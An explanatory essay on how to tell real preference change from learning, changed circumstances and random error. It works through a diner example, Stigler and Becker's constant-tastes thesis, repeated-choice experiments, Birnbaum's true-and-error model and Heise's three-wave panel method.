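# Preference change over time: telling endorsed change, learning and noise apart

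## Why the same person chooses differently at different times

Preference change is a shift over time in how a person ranks their options. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study it, as do people who build AI systems that learn what someone wants from that person's past choices. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and everyone who studies preference change has trouble telling why. The person may have changed their mind, misread the question, had a headache or learned some news, and the record of choices looks the same in each case.

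### Preferences, utilities and choices

A person prefers one option to another when they want it more. Theorists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both assumptions are idealisations. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) doubt that anyone choosing from a streaming service has ranked every film on it. A viewer who settles on a ranking gains preferences they didn't have before, which is also a preference change. Under transitivity, reversing one preference can require changing another. Someone who ranked beef above fish and fish above lentils, and who now ranks lentils above beef, has to revise at least one of the comparisons with fish.

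If a ranking over a finite list of options meets both conditions, one can write it as a utility function, u, which gives a higher number to a preferred option. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard method is to calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

A diner eats at the same restaurant once a week. She orders the meat dish for five weeks and the vegetarian dish in the sixth. Many economists have held that a preference is simply a pattern in choices, which leaves little to say about her except that the pattern broke. Strohmaier and Messerli instead treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. The word "slip" only makes sense on a view like this, because a slip is a choice that doesn't match what the chooser wants.

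Statistical models make room for the mismatch by letting utilities fix only the odds of a choice. The commonest rule for two options is the logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's utility rises further above the other. If the meat dish has a utility of 3 for the diner and the vegetarian dish 1, the gap is 2, and she orders meat with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Over six weeks, the chance of at least one vegetarian order is then 53 per cent, even if her utilities stay the same. With a gap of 4, that chance falls to about one in ten.

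The formula depends only on the gap between the two utilities, so adding ten to both doesn't change the result. The size of the gap can only be interpreted relative to the noise, so a gap of 2 may describe a careful person with a mild preference or a careless person with a strong one. The remaining 12 per cent could come from inattention or from unrecorded passing moods, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

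### Five accounts of the sixth week

The most mundane explanation is that she meant to order meat but pointed at the wrong line of the menu. Her utilities are still 3 and 1, and her odds of choosing each dish next week are unchanged. Researchers estimate how often such slips happen by repeating a question after a short interval.

She may also have learned something. Suppose a well-cooked vegetarian dish is worth 5 to her and a bland one 0, and she used to think this kitchen had a 20 per cent chance of cooking it well. Her expected utility was then 0.2 × 5 = 1, the figure used earlier. When a friend tells her about the new cook, her estimate rises to 80 per cent. The expected utility is now 4, against 3 for meat, and the logistic rule gives a 73 per cent chance that she orders vegetarian. She values good food, bland food and meat the same as before. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief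 Change to Preference Change*, give a similar example of someone who wants the sushi on a plate until they hear that it contains old fish. Both before and after the news, that person ranks eating fresh sushi above not eating, and not eating above eating stale sushi. The news changes only their belief about whether this sushi is fresh. The diner might also learn about herself, by trying the dish on a whim and finding that she likes it.

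A person may choose differently because their circumstances have changed, even though their preferences have not. In Lang and van der Torre's example, a walker wants to go out but no longer wants to once it rains. The walker has always preferred walking in sunshine to staying in, and staying in to walking in rain. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, mentions hunger, which comes and goes several times a day. If a diner has always preferred meat in cold weather and vegetables in hot weather, an observer who recorded the temperature with each order would see no change in preference.

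She may instead have gone off meat. She has heard nothing new and the weather is the same, but the meat dish that was worth 3 to her is now worth 0. Lang and van der Torre give the example of someone who tires of a favourite mustard and comes to prefer another brand. With meat at 0 and the vegetarian dish still at 1, the logistic rule gives a 73 per cent chance of a vegetarian order, the same as in the story about the new cook. However many more dinners we observed under the same conditions, we could not tell the two explanations apart.

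Finally, a colleague who disapproves of meat may have joined her table. Unlike the other explanations, pressure can work in several ways. She may order vegetables to keep the peace, in which case she always preferred vegetables without a quarrel to meat with one, and only her situation is new. The colleague may have told her facts about farming. Or months of mockery may have spoiled her appetite for meat. Attributing her choice to pressure identifies who caused the change and how, but not what changed in her.

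### Two separate questions

The causal question, then, is what changed, and it has four answers.

| What changed | Sixth week | What stayed the same | What later weeks would tend to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | She points at the wrong line | Beliefs, condition and tastes | The old odds return |
| Information | She hears of a new cook | Her liking for good food, bland food and meat | Vegetarian orders continue until contrary news arrives |
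| State | The day is hot | Her ranking for each kind of weather | Meat returns with the cold |
| Taste | She has tired of meat | What she knows, and the weather | Vegetarian orders continue, with the old cook still at the stove |

The borders between these explanations are partly the modeller's choice. Lang and van der Torre discuss Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. A modeller can describe this as a change in her circumstances or a change in Alice, depending on whether she counts as part of the world. In their sushi example, the eater's ranking reverses if the description of the options omits freshness, but stays the same if freshness is included. One event can also involve an error followed by learning, as when a diner gets the vegetarian dish by mistake and enjoys it.

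Whether a preference change is endorsed and whether it is legitimate are separate normative questions. A change is endorsed if the person approves of it on reflection. It is legitimate if it came about in a way that means others should follow the new preference when they act for her. If a friend orders on the diner's behalf in week seven, whether the friend should go by the new preference or the old one depends on whether the change was legitimate. Philosophers have proposed several rival tests for legitimacy.

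Neither part follows from the causal answer. Suppose the colleague lied and said that the kitchen's meat was off. Causally, her switch is learning, because she formed a sensible belief from what someone she trusted told her and ordered accordingly. Spohn holds that a preference for a means is rational to the extent that the beliefs behind it are, and by that standard her switch is perfectly rational. But it is hardly legitimate, and she will disown it once she finds out about the lie. Now suppose instead that she had wanted to eat less meat for years and one day finds the craving gone. No argument changed her taste, yet she is delighted with the change.

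The more troubling combination is when someone endorses a change that came about illegitimately. If the colleague's mockery worked well enough, she may now be glad to have lost her taste for meat, but the mockery also produced that gladness. People also sometimes regret a legitimate change, as when they lose their liking for rich food with age and remember how much they enjoyed it. Nobody interfered with them, and a considerate host would serve them something lighter despite their regret.

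People disagree about whether a change in basic tastes can be rational or irrational. Spohn reports that most people take such tastes as given, and that most of those who criticise them do so on moral grounds. Spohn is among the minority who think such tastes can also be judged rational or irrational, but admits to feeling guilty about how patronising that sounds.

### Stigler and Becker: look for the price

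Some economists would remove the last row from the table. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) reinterpreted the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. They wrote that one does not argue over tastes for the same reason one does not argue over the Rocky Mountains: both will be there next year, and they are the same for everyone. In their view, when behaviour changes, the economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

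"Price" here covers more than what shops charge. People rarely want goods for their own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Stigler and Becker therefore treat utility as depending on "commodities", which a household produces for itself from purchased goods, time, skill and knowledge. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is the cost to this person of producing one more unit. The shadow price can change even when shop prices don't.

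Stigler and Becker's main example is music. They explain why some people want more good music the more they hear by assuming a constant taste for "music appreciation". Listening builds up a skill, which they call consumption capital, so each later hour yields more appreciation. The shadow price of appreciation falls, and the listener consumes more of it. With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the user's capacity to produce it. Its shadow price rises and the user gets less of it, but if the demand for euphoria is insensitive enough to price, the user takes more heroin to make up the loss. One measurable consequence is that a tax should reduce consumption of a harmfully addictive good only a little, and that of a beneficially addictive good much more.

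Habit gets similar treatment. Searching for the best buy takes effort, so it makes sense to repeat an old choice for a while. If a search takes effort worth C, each purchase costs p, and the terms of the old choice worsen by a fraction δ with each repetition, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly the square root of 2C/(δp). Suppose the diner values the effort of studying the menu properly at 2.50, dinner costs 20, and her usual order becomes one per cent worse value each week. The formula gives the square root of 25, so she should order the usual five times and read the menu again in the sixth week. If the vegetarian dish has become the better buy by then, she switches, even though her tastes have not changed.

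Stigler and Becker argue that advertising supplies knowledge, "whether real or fancied". It leads the consumer to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a purchase yields more of the commodity, which lowers the commodity's shadow price as the consumer sees it. The colleague's lie about the meat would therefore count as a change in information. That classification of the cause is correct, but it settles little about whether the influence was legitimate. They explain fashion by a steady demand for social distinction. When others gain distinction by taking up something new, those who hold back lose some and have to follow to recover it. The diner would face the same pressure at a table where everyone else had stopped eating meat.

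Stigler and Becker described their thesis as an assertion about the world that cannot be proved directly, and they defended it as useful. They objected to shifting tastes as an explanation because of the "endless degrees of freedom they provide". Someone who can posit a new taste for every new choice can explain any series of choices after the fact, but cannot predict the next one.

### The reply: some changes go all the way down

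Philosophers of preference change distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. A preference is derived if other preferences, together with beliefs, ground and justify it. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you learn that the left one has won. You then prefer it because you always wanted a winning ticket. A preference is fundamental if no other preference grounds it in this way. The diner's new interest in the vegetarian dish after the news about the cook is derived, while her weariness of meat is fundamental if no other preference grounds it.

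A preference change prompted by news is not always learning. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all pleasure in company after a letter brings news of the death of someone they loved. The news causes the change but does not justify it, because it does not make parties a worse means to anything the person wanted. An analyst therefore needs more than a piece of news just before a switch to show that the switch was learning.

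They argue against Stigler and Becker partly from biology. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if heavy use left every fundamental preference intact. They expect similar effects from growing up and from pregnancy. They also question the simplicity of the constant-taste account of addiction, which needs an unobserved commodity, an unobserved stock of capital and an assumption about elasticity. Such additions can be as ad hoc as the taste change they replace. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) orders the alternatives by how much they allow to change. In the first model, only the agent's information changes. In the second, the agent's prior beliefs can change as well, and in the third, fundamental desires can too.

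The reply refutes the claim that tastes never change, since one clear case is enough, but it does not undermine the working advice of 1977. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves warn that it is too easy to posit a new preference whenever behaviour is puzzling, and that someone quick to do so might never have noticed the role of social distinction in fashion.

### What the dispute comes to in data

A list of choices alone may not distinguish a change in taste from a change in skill. A music lover's utility can be written as U(M(t, S), Z), where M is appreciation, t is hours of listening, S is accumulated skill and Z is everything else. Someone who sees only the hours can define a new function, V(t, Z; S), with the same values, and say that the taste for listening shifts as S grows. Both descriptions fit every possible choice of hours equally well.

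The two accounts make different predictions once S is tied to something measurable. If S stands for skill, it should depend on past listening and training, and a person who foresees its growth should spend extra hours listening while young. A listener whose demand jumps with no such history is evidence against the constant-taste account. Learning is also restricted, because someone who updates beliefs consistently cannot expect in advance to value the dish more on average. Before the diner tries the vegetarian dish, she gives it a 20 per cent chance of being worth 5 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth 0. She therefore values it at 1 now, and the probability-weighted average of her possible later valuations is also 1. If she can foresee that she will like it more by spring, something besides information must be changing her valuation, such as growing skill or a changing taste.

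In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) used a randomised intervention to change people's opportunities and examined whether this affected their competitiveness, confidence and attitude to risk. People differed considerably from one another at a single point in time. This poses a problem for the half of Stigler and Becker's 1977 hypothesis that says tastes are alike across people, although Stigler and Becker could attribute the differences to unequal stocks of experience.

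Even when we can't determine from the data whether a person's preferences changed, the description we choose affects what we can conclude about their welfare. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the harm is better off than if someone had kept the drug away, because a single constant utility function ranks the two lives. But if heroin alters fundamental preferences, the user has one ranking before the first dose and another after it, and "better off" has no definite meaning until someone decides which ranking counts.

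## Random error and how repeated questions separate it from a changed mind

If the diner says "vegetarian" at seven o'clock and "meat" at ten past, most people would blame carelessness. If she says "meat" both times one evening and "vegetarian" both times a week later, carelessness is a poor explanation, because she would have had to make the same slip twice. Psychologists have used this reasoning to measure how often people slip and how often they change their minds. Their method depends on an assumption about why people contradict themselves within minutes, and researchers disagree about that assumption.

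People often contradict their own earlier choices. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many of them did not always choose the same gamble from a pair. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, note that people switch even when they get no feedback to learn from and the experimenter pays for only one of their choices. The paper sorts the explanations into three classes.

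### Error, changing preferences or a deliberate mix

On the error account, the diner has a stable ranking and sometimes slips. A more detailed version, the drift-diffusion model, treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. At each instant t the total, X, becomes

X(t) = X(t−1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

where α sets how strongly the utilities pull and ε(t) is random noise. She picks A if the total reaches an upper threshold and B if it reaches a lower one. When the utilities are close the pull is weak, so she takes longer and errs more often.

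On the random-preference account, she never errs. Her utility function varies with her mood, her company and whatever is on her mind, and she always picks what she wants at that moment. The chance that she orders meat is the chance that her utility function that evening ranks meat higher.

The remaining possibility is that she gives different answers on purpose, to hedge or to avoid regret. In one such model, a person has several utility functions. Each gives a gamble a certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum worth as much as the gamble, and she values the gamble at the lowest of these. Suppose gamble A is worth 10 by one function and 6 by the other, while gamble B is worth 6 and 10. She values each gamble at 6, but a coin toss between them is worth between 6 and 8 by either function, so she would rather toss the coin than choose A or B herself.

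Even with many answers to a single question, it can be impossible to tell random error from a changing preference or a taste for variety. Suppose one diner always prefers meat but orders vegetables by mistake one time in ten, another actually prefers vegetables at one meal in ten, and a third orders vegetables at random one time in ten because she likes variety. If each order is independent of the earlier ones, their records will have the same statistics however long they run. The difference would still matter to a friend ordering for them, who should get the careless diner meat every time.

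### Asking three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question several times in a row and told them beforehand that it would be repeated. A mood should last longer than a few seconds, and someone who has just worked out an answer has no reason to work it out again, so any inconsistency that comes from moods or errors should mostly disappear.

In one experiment, 80 students in Los Angeles answered ten questions, each a choice between lotteries. In the first part, each question came up four times, spread out among the others and without warning. Later, seven of the ten came up three times in a row, and the students knew that they would. When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students gave different answers to at least one question, and 71 per cent still did when the repetitions came in a row.

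Nearly all the inconsistency was in four "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better. One of them offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56. Of the 80 students, 61 per cent were inconsistent in both parts of the experiment and 6 per cent were always consistent. Another 23 per cent were inconsistent only when the repetitions were far apart, which is the pattern that both the error account and the random-preference account predict.

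Other details also suggest that students mixed their answers deliberately. In one of the spaced-out rounds for each question, students could pay a token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a coin for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Someone maximising a single expected-utility function at that moment has no reason to pay. Of the students who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, and whose written explanations two coders classified alike, 79 per cent said they had done it deliberately, and nobody reported a mistake. Their timing also fits this explanation. When hard questions were repeated in a row, the median student took seven seconds over the first answer and two over each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

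Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their test relies on an added assumption that a person's utility function stays the same across consecutive repetitions. If preferences can change from one repetition to the next, the random-preference account could still explain the results. High stakes did not remove the effect. With prizes ten times larger, half of 26 students at another university still varied their answers to the lottery question above. In a group choosing between payments now and in two weeks, 34 per cent also varied their answers, as did 42 per cent of a group dividing money between themselves and others.

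The results also count against the logistic rule, which says that the odds depend only on the gap between two utilities. One of the easy questions offered a sure 17 tokens or an even chance of 17 or 18. The expected values differed by only half a token, but only about one student in twenty wavered. On the hard questions the gap was as large as 7.25 tokens, and between 39 and 51 per cent wavered when the repetitions were far apart. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives an older example of the same problem. Someone who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome, but adding the dollar does not help them choose between Rome and Paris. The odds seem to depend on how hard two options are to compare as well as on how far apart they are in value.

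A replication with 49 students, Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, supports the basic finding but weakens part of the interpretation. In it, 84 per cent of participants were inconsistent when repetitions of a question were far apart, and 65 per cent were when the repetitions were consecutive. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that people who were inconsistent in one condition tended to be inconsistent in the other, and took this as a sign of a common motive. The replication did not find this correlation on the hard questions. In the distant condition, 24 per cent of participants were inconsistent even when one option was plainly better, which looks like ordinary error.

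Adamo and Coricelli also recorded how far each participant's mouse strayed from a straight path to the chosen option. In consecutive repetitions, the paths became much straighter after the first answer, as if people were carrying out a plan. In distant repetitions, most people's paths were no more crooked when they switched than when they repeated their earlier choice. Adamo and Coricelli read this as deliberate balancing across trials, but the evidence seems weak, because a person whose preference had really changed since the last time might move the mouse just as smoothly.

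### Whether people want the mixture

If people vary their answers because they prefer a mixture to either option alone, they should keep the mixture when someone offers it to them. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested this online with 900 participants, of whom 676 remained after exclusions.

In the first part, participants divided weight between two lotteries, A and B. Some used a slider and others answered the same question ten times. If someone put 70 per cent on A, the computer calculated the single lottery equivalent to a 70:30 mix of A and B. In the second part, the participant divided weight between that mixture and one of the original lotteries, say A. Someone who had wanted the mixture should put everything on it. Someone who prefers A but chooses noisily should lean towards A again, since the mixture is partly B. Participants could also skip a question and accept an undisclosed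 lottery, which Adeney used as a rough sign that they had no settled preference.

About half the first-part slider answers mixed the two lotteries. Among these mixed answers, the share that fitted each explanation was as follows.

| Treatment | Wants the mixture | Expected by chance | Noisy choice | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 18.2% | 75.7% | 60–69% |
| Ten repeated answers | 11.4% | 18.2% | 78.4% | 60–68% |
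| Slider, with participants told their mixtures would return | 23.7% | 18.2% | 75.7% | 60–68% |

Adeney concludes that noisy choice is the main cause of mixing and that under 15 per cent of observations fit a taste for mixtures. But in the last row, where people knew that their own mixtures were coming back, nearly a quarter of the answers fitted such a taste, more than chance would give. The 75 per cent for noisy choice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone setting the sliders at random would land in the right region at least 60 per cent of the time.

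This is less direct evidence against Agranov and Ortoleva than it might seem. A student who likes to "give each a try" may put 70 per cent on her favourite in the first part and 70 per cent on it again in the second. She is varying her answers on purpose, but Adeney's test classifies her as a noisy chooser. The test does count against one specific theory of why people mix, which is that they want the mixture itself most. Adeney's category of noisy choice also covers both errors around a fixed preference and preferences that are redrawn each time, so the experiment can't distinguish between those two.

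### The true-and-error model

To separate random error from real change, researchers need to ask each question at least twice in a session and again in later sessions. The true-and-error model describes the answers they should expect. The model grew out of work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, and *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) sets out its simplest form.

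The model assumes that the diner has one true preference throughout a session, though it may be different in the next. Whatever she truly prefers, she gives the wrong answer with probability e, which is less than one half, and her errors are independent of one another. Let p be the proportion of sessions in which she truly prefers vegetarian. When the same question appears twice in a session, the probabilities are:

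P(vegetarian twice) = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²

P(meat twice) = (1−p)(1−e)² + pe²

P(vegetarian, then meat) = P(meat, then vegetarian) = e(1−e)

The last line doesn't contain p. To contradict herself within a session, she has to make exactly one error in two answers, and that is equally likely whichever dish she prefers. The rate of within-session reversals is therefore

W = 2e(1−e)

and one can work backwards from W to e. If she contradicts herself on 18 per cent of occasions, e is 0.10. (The equation also has the solution 0.90, which the model excludes.)

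Now compare an answer from one session with an answer from another. Let c be the probability that her true preference differs between the two. If it is the same, her answers disagree when she makes exactly one error, with probability W. If it differs, her answers disagree unless exactly one error hides the change, with probability 1 − W. The rate of between-session reversals is therefore

B = (1−c)W + c(1−W) = W + c(1−2W)

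Since 1 − 2W equals (1−2e)², this is the same as B = W + c(1−2e)². Rearranging gives

c = (B − W) / (1 − 2W)

If W is 0.18 and B is 0.26, then c is 0.08 divided by 0.64, or 0.125, so her true preference differs in one of every eight pairs of sessions. Subtracting W from B would have given 8 per cent, which is too low because errors sometimes conceal a change.

The model can be tested because it has only two unknowns, p and e, while the four answer patterns supply three independent frequencies. If the model is right, errors are as likely to turn "vegetarian, vegetarian" into "vegetarian, meat" as into "meat, vegetarian". If a person switches from meat to vegetarian within sessions five times as often as from vegetarian to meat, random error alone does not explain the switches.

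Measuring error by repeating questions also means researchers do not have to decide in advance which answers are mistakes. Even choosing a plainly worse gamble is not always a slip. In Birnbaum's 2021 study, two participants chose the worse gamble every time the other was at least as good whichever marble was drawn and better for at least one marble. Their answers to repeated questions matched 99 per cent of the time, so they were not being careless. They seem to have followed a rule of always taking the gamble with the narrower spread of prizes.

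### What the model finds in real choosers

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, used this approach to test whether odd choices were errors. One test concerned stochastic dominance, the principle that nobody should prefer a gamble whose chance of paying at least any given amount is never higher than the alternative's and is sometimes lower. After correcting for error, they found that most individuals systematically violated the principle in specially designed problems. In earlier work, they had found people who reversed their choices on all twenty problems between two blocks of questions. Random error around a fixed preference can't plausibly explain this, because even if every answer were a coin toss, all twenty choices would reverse only about once in a million tries.

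Birnbaum's 2021 study gives the most detailed data on individuals. Twenty-four students answered online, and he excluded two whose answers were close to random. The other 22 made the same twelve choices between gambles twice in each of 30 sessions, so they faced each choice 60 times. On average, two answers to the same question differed 13.5 per cent of the time within a session and 18.1 per cent between sessions. If we treat these averages as if they came from one person and one problem, the formulas give an error rate of about 7 per cent and a c of about 6 per cent.

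Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Birnbaum reports evidence of changing true preferences in 14 of the 22 participants, and only four were fully compatible with a single fixed pattern. One student's record shows a change especially clearly. One set of gambles paid the following prizes in dollars, depending on the colour of a marble.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
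| X | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27 | 5 | 5 |

At first the student usually preferred the safe gamble, Y, to X, and X to Z. After 21 sessions the student began choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the last eight sessions this pattern held for all four sets of gambles without a single contradiction. The pattern is circular and so violates transitivity, but in each pair the chosen gamble pays more than the other on two of the three colours. The student may have started counting colours as a shortcut.

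The model classifies this as a change in true preference. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) defines a true change as any change in how the person evaluates, weighs and combines the information, so "true" means little more than "not a random error". c would rise in the same way whether a student discovered a shortcut, grew bored with playing safe or learned something about the gambles.

The students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, so each session lasted about four minutes. These changes happened over an afternoon, in an unfamiliar task with small prizes, so they are weak evidence of how much people's values change over years.

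### Preferences that persist and shift

The basic model allows true preferences to differ between sessions but doesn't describe how they change. Birnbaum and Wan added a Markov model of that change, in which the chance of holding each preference in the next session depends only on the preference held in the current one. Their model combines a theory of how a person with given settings chooses between gambles, a rule for how those settings change over time, and an error rate for each problem.

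One example uses three gambles: a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 58 per cent chance of $92 and a 66 per cent chance of $84. In the theory of choice, a single number sets how heavily the odds count. As it rises in small steps from 0.50 to 0.65, the person's ranking goes from riskiest-first to safest-first. The middle gamble overtakes the riskiest, then the safest overtakes the riskiest, and finally the safest overtakes the middle one. If such numbers drift slowly, a person will therefore swap neighbouring options one pair at a time and seldom reverse the whole ranking at once.

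In a simulation of this kind, Birnbaum sets each session's value to a weighted average of the last value and a random draw:

new value = w × old value + (1 − w) × random draw

The person never changes when w is one, drifts gradually when w is close to one, and starts afresh in each session when w is zero.

Persistence leaves a trace in the data. Take the simplest case, with two possible preferences and a probability s of switching from either to the other between neighbouring sessions. After k sessions, the probability that the preference differs from the starting one is

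c(k) = (1 − (1 − 2s)^k) / 2

This allows for people who switch and then switch back. If s is 0.125 and W is 0.18, the between-session reversal rate is 26 per cent for neighbouring sessions, 32 per cent for sessions two apart and 42 per cent for sessions five apart, and it levels off at 50 per cent. If preferences were drawn afresh each session, the rate would be the same for every gap. The test is therefore whether people contradict themselves more as the gap between sessions grows, and in the 2021 study they did. The correlation between gap and reversals was positive for 21 of the 22 students, with a median of 0.79, and statistically significant for 15.

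### The dispute over independence

That finding bears on a dispute that began with a different question. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober wanted to know whether people's preferences are transitive. They tested a random-preference model in which a person holds a probability distribution over complete rankings. It implies that for any three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

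To test this, they estimated each probability from how often a person chose one gamble over the other. In their statistics, they treated repeated answers to a question as independent draws with fixed odds and found that nearly everyone's choices fitted the model.

Birnbaum objected that answers are not independent if people change their minds. In his example, a person faces the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, choosing A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the last twelve. The person chooses B 60 per cent of the time. If the answers were independent draws with that probability, 48 per cent of blocks would contain two different answers, but none does. The true-and-error model assumes that errors are independent, but answers in the same session are not, because they share a true preference.

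Pooling answers from before and after a change can make transitive preferences look circular, or hide circular ones. Suppose someone ranks X above Y above Z a third of the time, Y above Z above X another third, and Z above X above Y the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but in the pooled answers X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time, which looks like a circle. Conversely, the pooled answers of the student who ended up choosing in a circle satisfy the inequality above in all four sets of gambles, because pooling averages the later sessions with the earlier ones.

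Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply* (2013). They pointed out that only the statistical test, not the inequality itself, requires independence. They then ran an established test of independence on the data, counting how often each person switched choices between one presentation of a pair and the next. The result was significant in 17 of 540 cases, about 3 per cent, which is no more than chance would produce. They also applied Birnbaum's own tests to all three sets of gambles in the experiment, where he had used only one. None of the 18 participants failed the tests in all three sets. Because the sets were interleaved, it is hard to see how someone's preferences could drift on one set, which came up every fourth question, but not on the others.

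They also argued that Birnbaum's tests have unknown false-alarm rates, and that the standard true-and-error model assumes independent answers too. Birnbaum replied that their "standard" version is the special case in which a person has only one true preference and never changes it.

In the original data, the failure to replicate across the three sets is a serious point against Birnbaum. The clean result on the established test is weaker evidence, since each of those 540 tests used only 20 answers and would easily miss a slow or partial drift. The experiment also had no repetitions within short sessions, so nobody could use it to estimate error separately. The 2021 study was designed for that purpose, and it makes a strong case for dependence. False alarms can't explain that result. In simulations by Cha and colleagues, tests that should have raised a false alarm 1 per cent of the time did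 so at most 1.4 per cent of the time, whereas 15 of Birnbaum's 22 students showed a significant correlation at the 1 per cent level.

### When a reversal within a session is not an error

The true-and-error model depends on treating contradictions within a session as mistakes. If the diner can change her mind between the starter and the main course, some of W is real change, and the model will overstate her error rate and understate how much her preferences change.

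The earlier figures, with W at 0.18 and B at 0.26, fit an error rate of 10 per cent and a true preference that differs in 12.5 per cent of pairs of sessions. They fit equally well if she errs 5 per cent of the time, changes her mind within 10.5 per cent of sessions and has a different preference in about 20 per cent of pairs of sessions. If she never errs, the rate of real difference is the full 26 per cent. So if within-session reversals are some blend of errors and real changes, c lies somewhere between 12.5 and 26 per cent, and W and B alone don't determine where. For the averages in the 2021 study, the range is about 6 to 18 per cent.

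Fast learning can be detected when it makes one kind of reversal more common than the other. If people discover during a session that they like the vegetarian dish, for example, they will switch towards it more often than away from it. When there are several related questions, a real change also tends to move several answers together, while independent errors do not. Birnbaum reports that when he and a colleague simulated data in which preferences changed within sessions, their statistical tests correctly rejected the model. In the 2021 study, the model failed for three of the 22 students, including the one who ended up choosing in a circle. But on a single question, a preference that shifts back and forth with no overall direction produces both kinds of reversal equally often, so it cannot be distinguished from error.

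Deliberate randomisation is harder to catch. A diner who decides to order vegetarian one time in ten, at random, has a W of 18 per cent and a B of 18 per cent. The model reports a firm preference for meat, an error rate of 10 per cent and no change. Those figures are calculated correctly, but they misdescribe her because her vegetarian orders are deliberate. If she instead chose one of each whenever a question came up twice, W would rise to 100 per cent. The model allows a W of at most 50 per cent, so such extreme balancing would be visible, but milder balancing would be mistaken for carelessness. This is a concern for Birnbaum's data, because most of his twelve problems were of the kind that Agranov and Ortoleva call hard, and students who saw each one 60 times in two hours probably noticed the repetition.

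Memory can bias the estimate the other way. If a participant remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, her W will be too low, and the model will underestimate error and overestimate change. The same happens if she misreads a question the same way twice in one session and reads it correctly in the next. Researchers scatter filler questions between repetitions to make the first answer harder to remember, but a longer gap also gives her more time to change her mind.

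One remedy would be to combine the two designs by adding a few announced repetitions in a row to each session of a true-and-error study. Someone who contradicts herself within seconds, knowing that the question is the same, is unlikely to have misread it or to have learned anything. How often she reverses her answer on these repetitions would roughly indicate how much of W is deliberate.

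## How much of the change measured over years is real

Birnbaum's students gave all their answers in one afternoon. To study change over years, researchers use panels, in which the same people answer the same questions every year or two. Each round of interviews is called a wave. Some panels have followed thousands of people for decades, but participants usually answer each question only once per wave, so researchers can't estimate error from repeated answers within a session.

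Researchers usually summarize change between two survey waves with a retest correlation. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. Suppose a thousand people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, do so again two years later, and the correlation is 0.50. That could mean that many of them became bolder or more cautious, or that nobody changed and people just place themselves on the scale rather haphazardly.

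Two quantities are mixed together here. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's answers that isn't random error. Stability is the correlation between people's true positions at the two waves. If reliability is the same both times, then

retest correlation = reliability × stability

A correlation of 0.50 between two waves could reflect a reliability of 0.50 and no change, or perfect measurement and a great deal of change. Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that two waves give only one equation, in which the correlation is the product of two unknowns, reliability and stability. "Error" in this work includes anything that doesn't carry over to the next wave, such as a misread question or a bad mood on the day of the interview.

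### What a third wave adds

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise found a way out. Error lowers the correlation between distant waves no more than it lowers the correlation between neighbouring ones, whereas change accumulates. Call the reliability ρ, the stability between the first two waves s12 and the stability between the last two s23. Then

r12 = ρ × s12

r23 = ρ × s23

r13 = ρ × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels everything except one ρ:

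ρ = r12 × r23 / r13

Dividing r12 by this gives the stability from wave 1 to wave 2:

s12 = r13 / r23

If neighbouring waves correlate at 0.50 and the first and third at 0.45, reliability is 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and stability is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. People's true positions have hardly moved, and most of the apparent change is error. If the first and third waves correlated at only 0.25, reliability would be 1 and stability 0.50.

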